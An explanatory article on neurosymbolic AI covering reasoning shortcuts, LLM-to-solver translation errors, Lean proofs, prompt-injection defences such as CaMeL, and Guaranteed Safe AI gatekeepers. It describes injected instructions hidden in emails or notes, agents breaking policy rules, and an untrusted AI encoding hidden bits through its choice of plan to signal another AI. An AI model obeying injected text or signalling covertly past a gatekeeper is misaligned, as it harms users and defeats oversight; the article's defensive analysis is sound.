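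Real programs never fit their data perfectly, and a small error rate in the answers can hide a larger one in the symbols. Suppose a network misreads 1% of digits, and a program computes each answer from two of them. In the worst case, the answer might be wrong only when the network misreads both digits in the same way, which happens about once in 10,000 pairs. A 2023 theorem by Wang and colleagues limits how large the symbol error rate can be when the network processes each image separately. With k images, it is at most roughly the kth root of the answer error rate, provided that the rules give a different answer for each digit when all k images show the same one. Addition meets this condition because 0 + 0, 1 + 1, 2 + 2 and so on are all different, but XOR does not, because 0 XOR 0 and 1 XOR 1 are both 0.

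Software can check a task for shortcuts in advance. The benchmark collection rsbench, which Bortolotti and colleagues released in 2024, includes a tool called countrss that writes the conditions for a fitting assignment as a logical formula and estimates how many solutions the formula has. An exact count would take too long for most practical tasks, but the estimate is close with high probability. In 2026 Takemura and colleagues described a procedure that can certify that a task has no shortcuts. The procedure is sound, so developers can trust a certificate as long as their description of the task is right.

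### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to label the symbols. For the XOR program that processes digits separately, one labelled digit is enough to tell the correct assignment from the swapped one. Larger tasks can require many more labels. In the worst case, people would have to label every combination of symbols, and the number of combinations doubles with each additional yes-or-no symbol. Another AI model could supply the labels, but according to the survey, large pre-trained models can misidentify even basic visual features.

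Labels alone were not always enough. In the test with 16 pairs of digits, DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks still had digit scores below 1 after some digit labels were added. Combining the labels with a term that rewards the network for using a wide range of digits raised the scores to 88.0 and 98.6, respectively. With semantic loss, the same combination reached only 41.5.

Developers can also train one network on several tasks that share symbols. If the program has to give both the sum and the product of two digits, it can no longer read 4 and 5 as 3 and 6, because 3 × 6 is 18, not 20. It could still swap 4 and 5 until an example such as 5 + 5 = 10 rules that out. In the 2023 experiments with three pairs of digits, DeepProbLog scored 0.0 on the digits when it learned only sums, 37.6 when it learned only products, and 99.8 when it learned both.

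The second task must be chosen well, and someone has to collect answers for it. Asking which digit is larger would not have been enough for the examples 4 + 5 and 3 + 2, because a network could read them as 3 + 6 and 4 + 1, which have the same sums and the larger digit in the same position. The survey lists designing suitable tasks as an open problem.

An extra rule can sometimes keep the network from confusing one symbol with another. For example, the driving program could also have a rule that a traffic light cannot be red and green at once. If a pedestrian then crosses in front of a green light, the network cannot represent the pedestrian as a red light without breaking that rule. Adding the rule takes little work, but it requires an expert who notices the ambiguity and training images that show pedestrians at green lights. This method cannot help with arithmetic, because adding a rule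 to addition would change what addition means.

Another approach requires a second network to reconstruct the image from the symbols and some extra information about style. If the first network labels both 2 and 3 as 4, the label no longer determines which digit the second should draw. This prevents the first network from giving different digits the same label, but not from swapping their labels. Reconstructing an image of a street is also much harder than reconstructing a digit.

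Uncertainty estimates alert people to a shortcut without removing it. A method called *bears* trains several networks and encourages them to learn different shortcuts. One might represent pedestrians as red lights and another might do the reverse, while both recognise green lights correctly. Averaging their outputs gives low confidence for pedestrians and red lights and high confidence for green lights. According to the survey, five to ten networks have been enough in practice, but training that many still multiplies the computation required. Developers can then ask people to label only the low-confidence symbols, which takes fewer labels than choosing examples in the usual way.

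An ordinary network often cannot represent this kind of uncertainty. Suppose the images in the XOR task show 1 and 0. To reflect the possible swap, a network should give "1 and 0" and "0 and 1" a probability of 0.5 each, since both lead to the right answer. But most networks in these programs give each digit its own independent probability. If both probabilities are 0.5, "1 and 1" and "0 and 0" each get 0.25, although both lead to the wrong answer. Training on the answers therefore pushes the network towards confidence in one assignment, whether or not it is correct. NeSyDM, a newer method, avoids this with a single network that fills in the symbols one step at a time, so that each can depend on the others.

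In the survey's comparison of remedies, several methods prevented all shortcuts in arithmetic tasks. Researchers had tested four methods, including direct labels for the symbols, on the BDD-OIA driving data, and none prevented all shortcuts there.

### Testing the promise with Scallop

If the symbols are reliable, a hybrid might also be harder to attack or confuse than an ordinary network. Researchers at the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory tested this in *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms*. They used Scallop, a language similar to DeepProbLog that saves time by considering only the k most likely ways to reach each answer. In the earlier example with binary digits, two combinations give the sum 1, with probabilities 0.18 and 0.08. With k = 1, Scallop would use 0.18 instead of the full 0.26.

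For each task, the researchers compared a hybrid with an ordinary network. Both processed the input with the same main network, but the hybrid passed that network's output to a written program, while the ordinary network passed it to further learned layers. Without this control, a difference in results could come from one system having a better main network.

The attacker knew everything about each system, including its rules, and could change every pixel or sound sample by a small amount. The researchers measured how much of its original accuracy each system lost. These are the results for hybrids with k = 3:

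| Task | Accuracy, network | Accuracy, hybrid | Share lost to attack, network | Share lost to attack, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add three digits | 97.5% | 97.8% | 18.1% | 6.6% |
| Add five digits | 28.3% | 96.3% | 99.1% | 10.4% |
| Count the 3s and 4s among five digits | 97.5% | 98.1% | 31.4% | 9.0% |
| Classify photographs | 77.2% | 71.3% | 97.2% | 94.3% |
| Identify leaves | 86.3% | 81.8% | 60.0% | 70.5% |
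| Recognise spoken words | 86.2% | 84.8% | 66.4% | 86.9% |
| Find connected dots | 72.6% | 73.4% | 71.3% | 99.0% |

The attacks differed in strength between tasks, so only comparisons within a row are fair. The hybrids did best in arithmetic, but that row is a poor test of robustness because the network failed to add five digits. The counting task is more convincing because both systems were almost equally accurate without an attack. The hybrid also lost less of its accuracy when images in that task were blurred, rotated or otherwise damaged (14.5%, compared with 27.8% for the network).

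The advantage disappeared when the rules were less exact. To classify photographs, the hybrid recognised 11 traits, such as "has wheels" and "has feathers", and looked up the matching class. It was less accurate than the network, and the attack defeated both. The leaf hybrid used shape, edge and texture as its symbols, and the word hybrid used speech sounds. In both tasks, the attack did more damage to the hybrid than to the network. One speech hybrid with a larger k was fairer than the network, with an accuracy gap of 2.6 percentage points between speakers from majority and minority groups, compared with 6.5 for the network.

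The claim about data had a similar outcome. With 5% of the training examples, the hybrid added three digits with 91.7% accuracy, compared with 17.8% for the network. When counting 3s and 4s, the hybrid scored 95.0% and the network 93.0%. The hybrid did worse than the network on photographs, with 30.1% against 41.1%, and slightly worse on words. Written rules saved much data when they replaced something that was hard to learn, such as the arithmetic of sums that rarely occur.

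The hybrid system in the last row of the table learned a shortcut. Its task, called Pathfinder, was to decide whether a path joins two dots in a small image. The network had to mark which pixels contained dots and which neighbouring pixels were connected, and a program then followed the connections. When the researchers plotted these symbols over the images, they found that the network marked the same circuit of connections in every image and switched a single dot on or off to produce the answer, instead of tracing the path.

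An attack removed 97% of one Pathfinder hybrid's accuracy, 99% of another's, and 71% of the ordinary network's. The researchers concluded that shortcuts make a system more vulnerable. That is plausible, because an attacker has to change only one symbol to reverse the answer. But the evidence comes from a single task, and the leaf and speech hybrids were also easier to attack, although the researchers reported no shortcuts in them.

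Readable symbols clearly helped here by letting the researchers discover the problem from a plot. Judged by accuracy alone, the faulty hybrid would have looked slightly better. But someone has to inspect the symbols, and earlier work with Scallop on the same task had not reported the shortcut.

### What the logic can guarantee, and at what cost

In a paper that came out of a French research workshop in October 2026, Marra and colleagues treat shared meaning as fundamental to any guarantee about these systems. Even a specification that captures what the user wanted is not enough if the network's symbols have unintended meanings. Explanations have a similar limit, because a trace of the rules faithfully shows how the program got from symbols to answer but not how the network arrived at the symbols. They consider it an open question when guarantees about the parts of a system extend to the whole.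 The same question arises when a language model translates a problem for a solver, since the translation may be wrong.

Even when the symbols are right, the logic can take a lot of computation because the number of combinations grows quickly. DeepProbLog avoids listing them all by compiling the rules into a circuit that reuses intermediate results. A small circuit is fast to evaluate, but in the worst case the circuit's size grows exponentially with the size of the rules. Adding up the probabilities of the combinations exactly is #P-hard in general, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula.

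Marra and colleagues reject the conclusion that such methods cannot scale. They argue that many uses do not require an exact answer. Some algorithms compute a lower and an upper bound on the probability and tighten them as they run. In the binary example, suppose an algorithm has examined only "1 and 0", with a probability of 0.18, and "1 and 1", with 0.72. The first gives the sum 1 and the second does not, so the probability of the sum 1 must lie between 0.18 and 1 − 0.72 = 0.28. If the question is whether this probability exceeds 0.5, the algorithm can stop there, having proved that it does not. Researchers have also run the circuits on graphics processors and trained networks to approximate the results.

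Training can often use approximations, because a slightly wrong gradient still moves the network in a useful direction. In protein design, approximation has made it possible to train on samples with several thousand amino acids that all interact. Certifying an output while the system runs may need an exact result or a proved bound, and therefore much more computation. Where that is too slow, Marra and colleagues suggest proving bounds on the probability of a violation, certifying only some components, or limiting the guarantee to specified operating conditions.

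## Language models joined to solvers and proof checkers, 2022 to 2026

DeepProbLog and similar programs learn their symbols from examples, one task at a time. A large language model has already been trained on huge amounts of text and code, so it can write logical formulas with symbols named after ordinary words. Researchers could therefore connect language models to existing reasoning software without training anything new.

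In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), Doug Lenat and Gary Marcus argued that any trustworthy general AI would need to combine language models with symbolic reasoning. Lenat had spent four decades building Cyc, a system that reasons from handwritten rules about everyday life. Marcus is a cognitive scientist who has long criticised reliance on neural networks alone. They complained that language models produce text that is plausible but not necessarily correct. They thought Cyc could reject a model's fabrications and support each answer with a chain of reasoning that people could inspect.

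Cyc was meant to fix the brittleness of expert systems by giving them common sense. A reader of "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet" knows that the horse's head is wet because horses have heads and barns do not. By 2023, Cyc's staff had spent about 2,000 person-years writing tens of millions of rules like these.

Lenat and Marcus acknowledged that Cyc's conclusions were arguments, not proofs. In one example, a person sees their daughter take her first step, and Cyc must infer whether the person is smiling. It combines the rules that a daughter is one's child, that people love their children, that a loved one's achievement makes people happy, and that happy people smile. Each deduction is valid, but most of the rules are only usually true. If a chain used five independent rules that each held 95% of the time, all five would hold only 77% of the time. Cyc also had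 a general theorem prover for questions that its faster, specialised reasoners could not answer. Lenat said the team had quietly switched it off about ten years earlier, after more than a million queries in a row that reached it had timed out.

The proposal also required translation between English and Cyc's logical language. The Cyc team had GPT-3 translate a question about whether someone had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain date. The translation looked nearly right at first, but it represented the date, rather than the person, as touching the object. Lenat and Marcus hoped that Cyc could repair such drafts.

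Lenat died a month after the paper appeared. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) described Cyc's reception outside Lenat's company as "lukewarm", possibly because the system was closed. Most researchers instead connected language models to freely available solvers and ran into the same problem with translation.

### An exact answer to the wrong question

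The usual pipeline has three steps:

1. A language model translates the question and any relevant rules into logic.
2. A solver works out what follows from them.
3. The language model, or a simple template, turns the result back into ordinary language.

A solver can be a great help with problems that involve several interacting rules. In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, An, Bayless and colleagues give the example of a senior with $35.40 who wants to enter a park that charges $37.50 in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee. Visitors can pay up to half the fee with credits, but doing so reduces the discount to 25%. Credits cost $0.60 each, are worth $1 and come in batches of five. A 10% tax applies to the total. The problem is to work out whether the senior can get in.

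```
                            cash only    with 15 credits
after the discount           $22.50          $28.13
with the processing fee      $32.50          $38.13
actual cost before tax       $32.50          $32.13
with tax                     $35.75          $35.34
```

The senior can get in with $35.40, but only by accepting the smaller discount. Two Claude models from 2025 wrongly approved a chatbot's answer that the money was not enough. The solver found the combination with credits because it searches every possibility the rules allow.

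Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found in *CPUNeSy* that adding a solver accounted for most of the improvement in accuracy on multi-step reasoning tasks. Extra checks on the facts the model supplied mainly caused the system to withhold doubtful answers.

However, a solver cannot tell whether the translation is right. Suppose a company offers parental leave to employees with more than 12 months' service, and the language model translates this as "at least 12". An employee with exactly 12 months' service asks about leave. To prove that the employee is eligible, the solver assumes the opposite and looks for a way to satisfy all three conditions:

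```
eligible = (months ≥ 12)     the translated rule
months = 12                  the employee
not eligible                 the opposite of the claim
```

The first two lines imply that the employee is eligible, which contradicts the third. The solver therefore validly proves that the employee can take leave. With the correct rule, months > 12, it would have proved the opposite.

Tests could easily miss this mistake, because the two rules give the same result for everyone except people with exactly 12 months' service. Given both versions, a solver could find the difference at once by searching for a number of months that satisfies one rule but not the other, and it would return 12. But anyone who already had the correct version would not need the translation.

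### How often translations are wrong

Researchers call machine translation into a formal language autoformalization. *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) distinguishes translations that will not run from those that run but change the original meaning. The first kind is easy to deal with because the solver reports an error and the model can try again. The problem in the parental-leave example comes from the second kind.

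Many benchmarks check only whether the final answer is right. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, point out that incorrect formulas can lead to right answers, much as reasoning shortcuts do. Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, collected 950 translations of 197 problems and used a solver to compare each with a reference translation. For 260 of the translations, the solver gave the expected verdict even though the translation was not equivalent to the reference. Some errors were as small as a reversed comparison sign.

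Singh and colleagues then trained a language model to detect such errors from the problem and its translation alone. Given one correct and one incorrect translation, it would score the correct one higher about 96% of the time. The model is a useful filter, but using it means relying on a neural network to judge whether the solver received the right problem.

Another way to check a translation without a reference is a round trip. The model translates a rule into logic, translates the logic back into English, and translates that English into logic again. A solver checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, tried this with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. Between 45% and 67% of the rules passed at the first attempt, depending on the model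 and the area of law. Having a model diagnose and repair the faulty step raised the pass rate to between 85% and 95% in the best version of the method.

A translation can pass the round-trip check and still be wrong. In the parental-leave example, the model would turn "months ≥ 12" into "at least 12 months" and then back into "months ≥ 12". The formulas match, so the check misses the mistake. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They used a separate language model to compare each original rule with its English reconstruction, and it flagged a change in meaning in about 16% of the rules that passed. That model also makes mistakes, but it flagged changes 1.4 to 2.5 times as often among the rules that failed, so passing is some evidence that a translation is right.

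The rules that no method could repair tended to have exceptions, nested conditions or thresholds that depended on something else. Others required a concept missing from the logical vocabulary. Laws and company policies are full of such features, so an average score on simpler sentences probably overstates how well translation would work on them.

Accuracy also varies with the model and the target language. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025), models had to reconstruct computer access rules from their own explanations of them. The best reasoning model produced an equivalent rule 93.7% of the time, while models without extended reasoning did so between 15.4% and 45.8% of the time. In *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026), an open model from OpenAI had an F1 score of 0.98 out of 1 when writing constraints with a Python library,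 but 0.69 when writing them in DIMACS, a format that replaces names with numbers.

Better models will make fewer mistakes, but a sentence may have no single correct translation into logic. Brunello and colleagues use the example "Every student passed some exam." One translation represents each exam separately, and another has only the property "passed some exam". Both are reasonable, but a solver cannot use the second to determine which exam a student passed. Symbol names do not determine what the symbols mean either, since a solver would treat "Student" and "P1" the same way. Anyone who starts from requirements in ordinary language to prove that an advanced AI system is safe will face the same problems.

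### What Amazon's 99% measures

Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), sells this kind of pipeline as a way to check chatbots. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" and "provable assurance". Amazon scientist Byron Cook said in All Things Distributed's *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI* (2026) that it let customers "prove correctness" for their AI's outputs. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeated the 99% figure in June.

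A customer uploads a policy, such as an airline's refund rules, and a language model translates it into logic. Experts can review and correct the translation. Whenever a chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the question and answer into logic. If their translations agree, a solver checks whether the answer follows from the policy.

An and colleagues, most of whom work at AWS, published an evaluation with 563 test cases, each run three times:

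```
                  valid answers    other answers
approved               169               10
not approved           962              548
```

An and colleagues reported a "soundness" of 99.4%, meaning that 10 of the system's 1,689 decisions were wrong approvals. This is a much weaker property than the soundness of a proof checker, which allows no wrong approvals. A system that approved nothing would score 100%, and about one in 18 of this system's approvals was wrong. An and colleagues recognised that cautious systems score well on this measure, so they also reported that the system approved only 14.9% of the valid answers. Its accuracy, the share of answers it classified correctly, was 42.4%.

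The advertisements do not define the 99% figure, so it may come from other data. If it refers to the same measure, "accuracy at detecting correct responses" is misleading, because the system failed to approve 85% of correct responses.

Caution can be sensible, because wrongly promising a bank customer an interest-free loan may do more harm than sending ten correct chatbot answers to a human for review. But with a single translation, Amazon's system had almost the same ratio of right to wrong approvals as a simpler method, which required three runs of an ordinary language model to agree. Amazon's system approved 317 valid answers and 27 that were not valid, while the simpler method approved 366 and 30. Requiring three translations to agree cut the Amazon system's wrong approvals from 27 to 10, but it also removed nearly half of the right ones.

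Nobody had reviewed the translated policies in this test. In a smaller study of Ryanair's refund policy, several hours of expert review reduced wrong approvals among 62 test cases from two to none and raised the share of valid answers approved from 25% to 45.5%. The reviewers had used about two-thirds of the cases while making corrections, so the improvement on new questions might be smaller. They also found an ambiguous sentence in the policy itself, whose meaning no translator could have settled. It offers a refund after a delay of at least five hours but does not make clear whether passengers who took the delayed flight can claim one.

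AWS's documentation is more careful than its advertisements. *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* warns that a "valid" result covers only what the policy's variables can express. If a student writes "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note", the system might approve this, because the policy may have no variable for whether a note is genuine.

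### Mathematics

The method has been far more successful in mathematics, where people can state exactly what they want to prove. A proof checker such as Lean takes a statement and a proof, both written in a formal language, and accepts the proof only if every step follows. Here is a complete example:

```
theorem swap (A B : Prop) (h : A ∧ B) : B ∧ A := ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

Everything before ":=" is the statement that if A and B are both true, then B and A are both true. The rest is the proof. The assumption h has two halves, h.1 for A and h.2 for B, and the proof combines them in reverse order. If a language model wrote ⟨h.1, h.2⟩ instead, Lean would reject it because h.1 is a proof of A in a place that requires a proof of B.

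Lean's kernel, the small program at its core, checks proofs of any length in the same way, whether they were written by a mathematician, a language model or a random number generator. A model can fail thousands of times before it finds a valid proof, and the failed attempts use only computing time. This is the same idea as the Simplex architecture, except that the trusted program does not depend on assumptions about brakes or sensors.

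In 2022, Wu, Jiang and colleagues found in *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* that a model could perfectly translate about a quarter of a set of competition problems into the language of Isabelle, another proof checker. To train AlphaProof, Google DeepMind later used a language model to translate about a million problems into formal statements. AlphaProof learned by trying to prove or disprove these statements in Lean, which checked every attempt. It could still practise on a mistranslated problem, so translation errors did little harm at this stage.

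At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. A second system solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. AlphaProof needed up to three days for a problem, and people had translated the problems into formal language by hand to make sure it was working on the right ones.

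By late 2026, AI systems were proving conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. On October 6, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is NP-hard. On November 23, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. For a 2 × 2 table of numbers with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The determinant is easy to compute even for large tables, but the proofs establish that the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent grows faster than any polynomial in the table's size.

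All three proofs came with versions that anyone could check in Lean, so mathematicians did not have to trust the companies or the models. A human referee might need months to go through a difficult proof and could still miss a mistake. These results are the strongest evidence that a symbolic component can make a neural network's output trustworthy, even when nobody understands how the network produced it.

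People still have to check that the formal statement is the one they care about. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose somebody formalises it with a mistaken definition of "prime" that includes every odd number. The proof is then very short, because any even number n is the sum of 1 and n − 1, which are both odd. Lean would accept this proof because it is correct under that definition.

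They also have to check which axioms the proof uses, because a proof can include its own conclusion as an axiom. Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on, so this is easy to catch. A mistake in the kernel could also let a false proof through, but running a second, independently written checker makes this less likely. None of these checks requires reading the proof. For a famous conjecture, specialists can compare the statement and its definitions with the published ones, which is usually much less work than refereeing.

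### Verified software

Programmers can use the same method to verify code. They write a specification, a language model writes the program and a proof that it meets the specification, and a checker accepts or rejects the result.

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, collected more than 12,000 specifications and tested how often language models could write code and prove that it met the specification. The success rate was 82% in Dafny, a language that leaves much of the proof to an automatic solver. It was 44% in Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs, and 27% in Lean. The problems differed between languages, so the figures do not show exactly how much harder one is than another. Models have improved greatly since then, so the rates are probably higher now.

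Language models are particularly useful for finding loop invariants, facts that remain true each time a program repeats a loop. This loop adds up the numbers from 1 to n:

```
i = 0, total = 0
while i < n:
    i = i + 1
    total = total + i
```

A suitable invariant is total = i(i + 1)/2. It is true at the start, when both sides are 0. If it is true before a pass through the loop, it is still true afterwards, because adding i + 1 to i(i + 1)/2 gives (i + 1)(i + 2)/2. The loop stops when i = n, so the final total is n(n + 1)/2. Checking an invariant is mechanical, although finding one can require ingenuity.

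*Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026) has one language model propose an invariant and explain why it works, while a second translates the explanation into logic so that a solver can find the faulty step. The second model sometimes leaves out a condition, which can make the first look for an error that does not exist. This wastes time but cannot make a false invariant pass the final check. A translation error is much more dangerous when it affects the specification, because no later step can catch it.

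Specifications can also be too weak. If a sorting program only has to put its output in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets the specification, and a checker would accept a proof that it does. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could write specifications themselves. The best model wrote a correct and complete one for only about half of the tasks.

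In the worst case, a specification is vacuous, meaning that it is true whatever the system does. Qayyum, Ul Ain and colleagues, in *Towards Reliable LLM-Assisted Verification Artifact Generation in EDA*, studied this problem in the design of computer chips. Suppose that a chip must respond to every request within three clock cycles, and that a language model writes the rule using the wrong signal, one that never switches on:

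```
if the signal is on, then respond within three cycles
```

A chip can never break a rule whose condition depends on an unused signal, even if the chip never responds to anything. Earlier research had found that a significant fraction of rules could pass in this way when engineers first verified a new chip. Qayyum and colleagues propose that tools check whether each rule's condition can ever occur and report the result alongside the proof. This check would catch the unused signal, but not a rule that allows four cycles instead of three.

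### Agents that cannot break certain rules

A language-model agent uses tools to do things such as sending emails or changing records. This makes it vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email with an instruction to forward the user's private files. Training models to ignore such instructions helps, but doesn't guarantee that they will.

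Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, presented CaMeL, a system that does not rely on the model to resist. Suppose that the user wants to send Bob a document that he requested at a meeting, and that the meeting notes contain his address and the name of the document:

1. One language model sees the user's request but not the notes. It writes a short program that opens the notes, extracts the address and the document's name, and sends the document.
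2. A second language model reads the notes and extracts these two items. It has no access to any tools.
3. A conventional interpreter runs the program. It keeps track of where each piece of data came from and who may see it, and checks a security policy before every use of a tool.

If an attacker has added "delete all files" to the notes, nothing happens, because the program contains no step that deletes files. The attacker could still replace Bob's address with another one. The policy might therefore let the interpreter send a document only to people who already have access to it, and require the user's approval for anyone else.

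CaMeL guarantees that text from an untrusted source cannot add actions to the program, and that no action violates the policy. This depends on a correct interpreter and a suitable policy, which somebody has to write. The guarantee does not cover the accuracy of the agent's answers, so an attacker could still plant false information that ends up in a summary. CaMeL also completed fewer tasks on AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for agents, than an agent without the defence (77% compared with 84%). Some tasks are difficult for it because the first model has to write the program before the format of the data is known.

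Simpler designs let the agent plan as it goes but, like a shield, check each of its actions against written rules. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) found that agents without such checks broke software-enforceable rules in 20% to 78% of runs, depending on the model and the tasks. Adding the checks made those violations impossible. The agents also completed at least as many tasks with the checks as without them, although not all of the improvements were statistically significant.

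*LeanGuard* (2026) uses Lean to prove that its procedure for checking an agent's actions is correct. The procedure allows an action only if a reviewed policy permits it, given what the agent has already done and the current state of the system. The proof assumes that the policy is right and that the information about the system's state is reliable.

These guarantees cover only the rules that somebody has formalised. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) examined an agent for handling medical records whose policy had 88 rules. Researchers had hand-written checks for 23 of them, and the agent never broke those 23, but it broke other parts of the policy in 167 of 300 ordinary runs and in 42 of 49 runs designed to provoke violations. Language models had translated the rules used to count these violations, so some of the violations could be translation errors.

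## Proposals for AI with quantitative safety guarantees, 2023 to 2026

A written rule can stop an AI agent from sending a file to a stranger, because the agent's own software does the sending. Much of what people fear from advanced AI, such as an epidemic or a failed power grid, happens later and further away. Since 2023, a group of prominent researchers has proposed requiring proofs about such harms as well.

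Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) made the boldest case in *Provably safe systems*. They argued that building AI to provably meet human requirements is "the only path which guarantees safe controlled AGI" (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities). They reasoned that no system, however intelligent, can do something that is provably impossible.

In one scenario, terrorists use AGI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make it and release it from drones. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted proofs to block the plot at every stage. The design software would release only designs that were provably safe for people, and the computer chips, DNA synthesis machines and drones would not operate without proofs of their own. Nobody would have to understand the AI, as long as it supplied a safety proof for each action it recommended.

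Tegmark also hopes to replace some networks altogether. In a talk called *Provably Safe AI*, he described what he called a toy example, a small network that had learned to add numbers. His group's software turned what the network had learned into Python code, and the researchers then proved in Dafny that the code adds any numbers correctly, including numbers not in the training data.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave the wider approach its name and usual form. Its seventeen authors include Tegmark, Omohundro and two of the best-known figures in AI, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They argue that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in a powerful system. For example, ChatGPT was evaluated for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of release. Their model is civil engineering, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the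 1870s collapsed within a decade and a better theory of structures later brought the rate below 0.4%.

### Three parts, each with levels

A guaranteed safe system in this sense has a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The specification defines which effects are acceptable, and the verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

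Suppose that an AI system controls the heater of a vat in a chemical plant. A very simple world model might be

```
heater on:    the temperature rises by 1 to 2 degrees a minute
heater off:   the temperature falls by 1 to 2 degrees a minute
```

The specification could be that the temperature always stays below 100 degrees. The model doesn't assign probabilities to the values between 1 and 2. Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to handle this kind of ignorance, called Knightian uncertainty, as well as ordinary uncertainty that people can express as a probability, such as a one-in-a-million chance that the heater's switch sticks.

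They rank the possible versions of each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The three scales are separate, so level 4 in one column is not equivalent to level 4 in another:

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions hidden in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A learned simulator that nobody can inspect | The intuitions of human judges | Improvised tests |
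| 2 | Learned causal models, tested against models that people made | Ordinary language, interpreted by an opaque AI system | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten rules for a few simple properties | Tests with randomly varied details |
| 4 | Models proved consistent with the laws of physics | Logic that uses neural networks to recognise human concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
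| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts that AI wrote and people audited | The same search, guided by the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Handwritten rules for comprehensive properties | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people want, in every context | The same, starting where failures are most likely |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
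| 9 | | | A sound upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

The vat has a level 3 specification. A level 5 world model is possible because some properties do not depend on the world. For example, the braking network's command can never be negative, whatever is on the road. Dalrymple and colleagues expect real systems to mix levels, with rigorous models of sensors and weaker ones of people. They consider only the top three levels of verifier strong enough for the guarantees they want.

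Level 4 specifications have the same weakness as neuro-symbolic programs, because the network's symbols may not mean what their names suggest.

### A plan that comes with a proof

The AI system that makes the plans can remain untrusted. Omohundro calls the trusted program that stands between it and the world a gatekeeper. In the chemical plant it could work like this:

1. People write and audit the world model and the specification.
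2. The AI, which has no direct access to the plant, receives a goal, such as running the heater for 12 of the next 18 minutes. It returns a plan and a proof that the plan is safe.
3. The gatekeeper checks the proof.
4. If the proof is valid, the plant carries out the plan. Otherwise a simple backup controller stays in charge.

Suppose that the vat is at 80 degrees, and that the AI proposes 8 minutes of heating, 6 minutes with the heater off and 4 more minutes of heating. Its proof is a list of the highest temperatures the model allows:

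```
at the start             80
after 8 minutes on       80 + 8 × 2 = 96
after 6 minutes off      96 − 6 × 1 = 90
after 4 minutes on       90 + 4 × 2 = 98
```

The gatekeeper only has to check the rules and the arithmetic. If the plan had ended with 5 minutes of heating, the last line would have been 100 and the gatekeeper would have rejected it, even though the real vat would probably have stayed cooler. In a plant with thousands of valves, the AI might need an enormous search to find a good plan and its proof, but the check would remain simple, as in Lean.

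An untrusted AI could still misuse its choice among valid plans. If 1,024 plans would pass the check, choosing one can convey 10 bits of hidden information, perhaps to another AI system. Nora Ammann, one of the seventeen authors, discusses this in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She suggests also requiring a proof that the plan is the only one that meets the requirements, so that the AI can only supply that plan or withhold it. Where that is impractical, the gatekeeper could limit how much information the choice can carry.

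### From the world model to the world

Suppose that the verifier has proved that, according to the world model, the probability of harm is at most ε. The real probability also depends on how far the model is from reality. One measure of this is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and reality give to any one event. If that distance is at most δ, then

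real probability of harm ≤ probability of harm in the model + δ ≤ ε + δ

The first step follows from the definition, because harm is one of the events that the distance covers. With ε = 10⁻⁶ and δ = 10⁻², the limit is 1.0001%, or about 1%. These figures for a chemical plant show how such a model could be wrong:

```
                        model        reality
runs normally          0.970000     0.960000
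shuts down safely      0.029999     0.030000
overheats              0.000001     0.010000
```

No event's probability differs by more than 0.01, so δ is 0.01. The model looks very good, and 50 test runs would have a 60% chance of showing no overheating. But overheating is 10,000 times as likely as the proved bound, ε. Even if a better proof lowered ε to one in a billion, the limit would still be about 1%.

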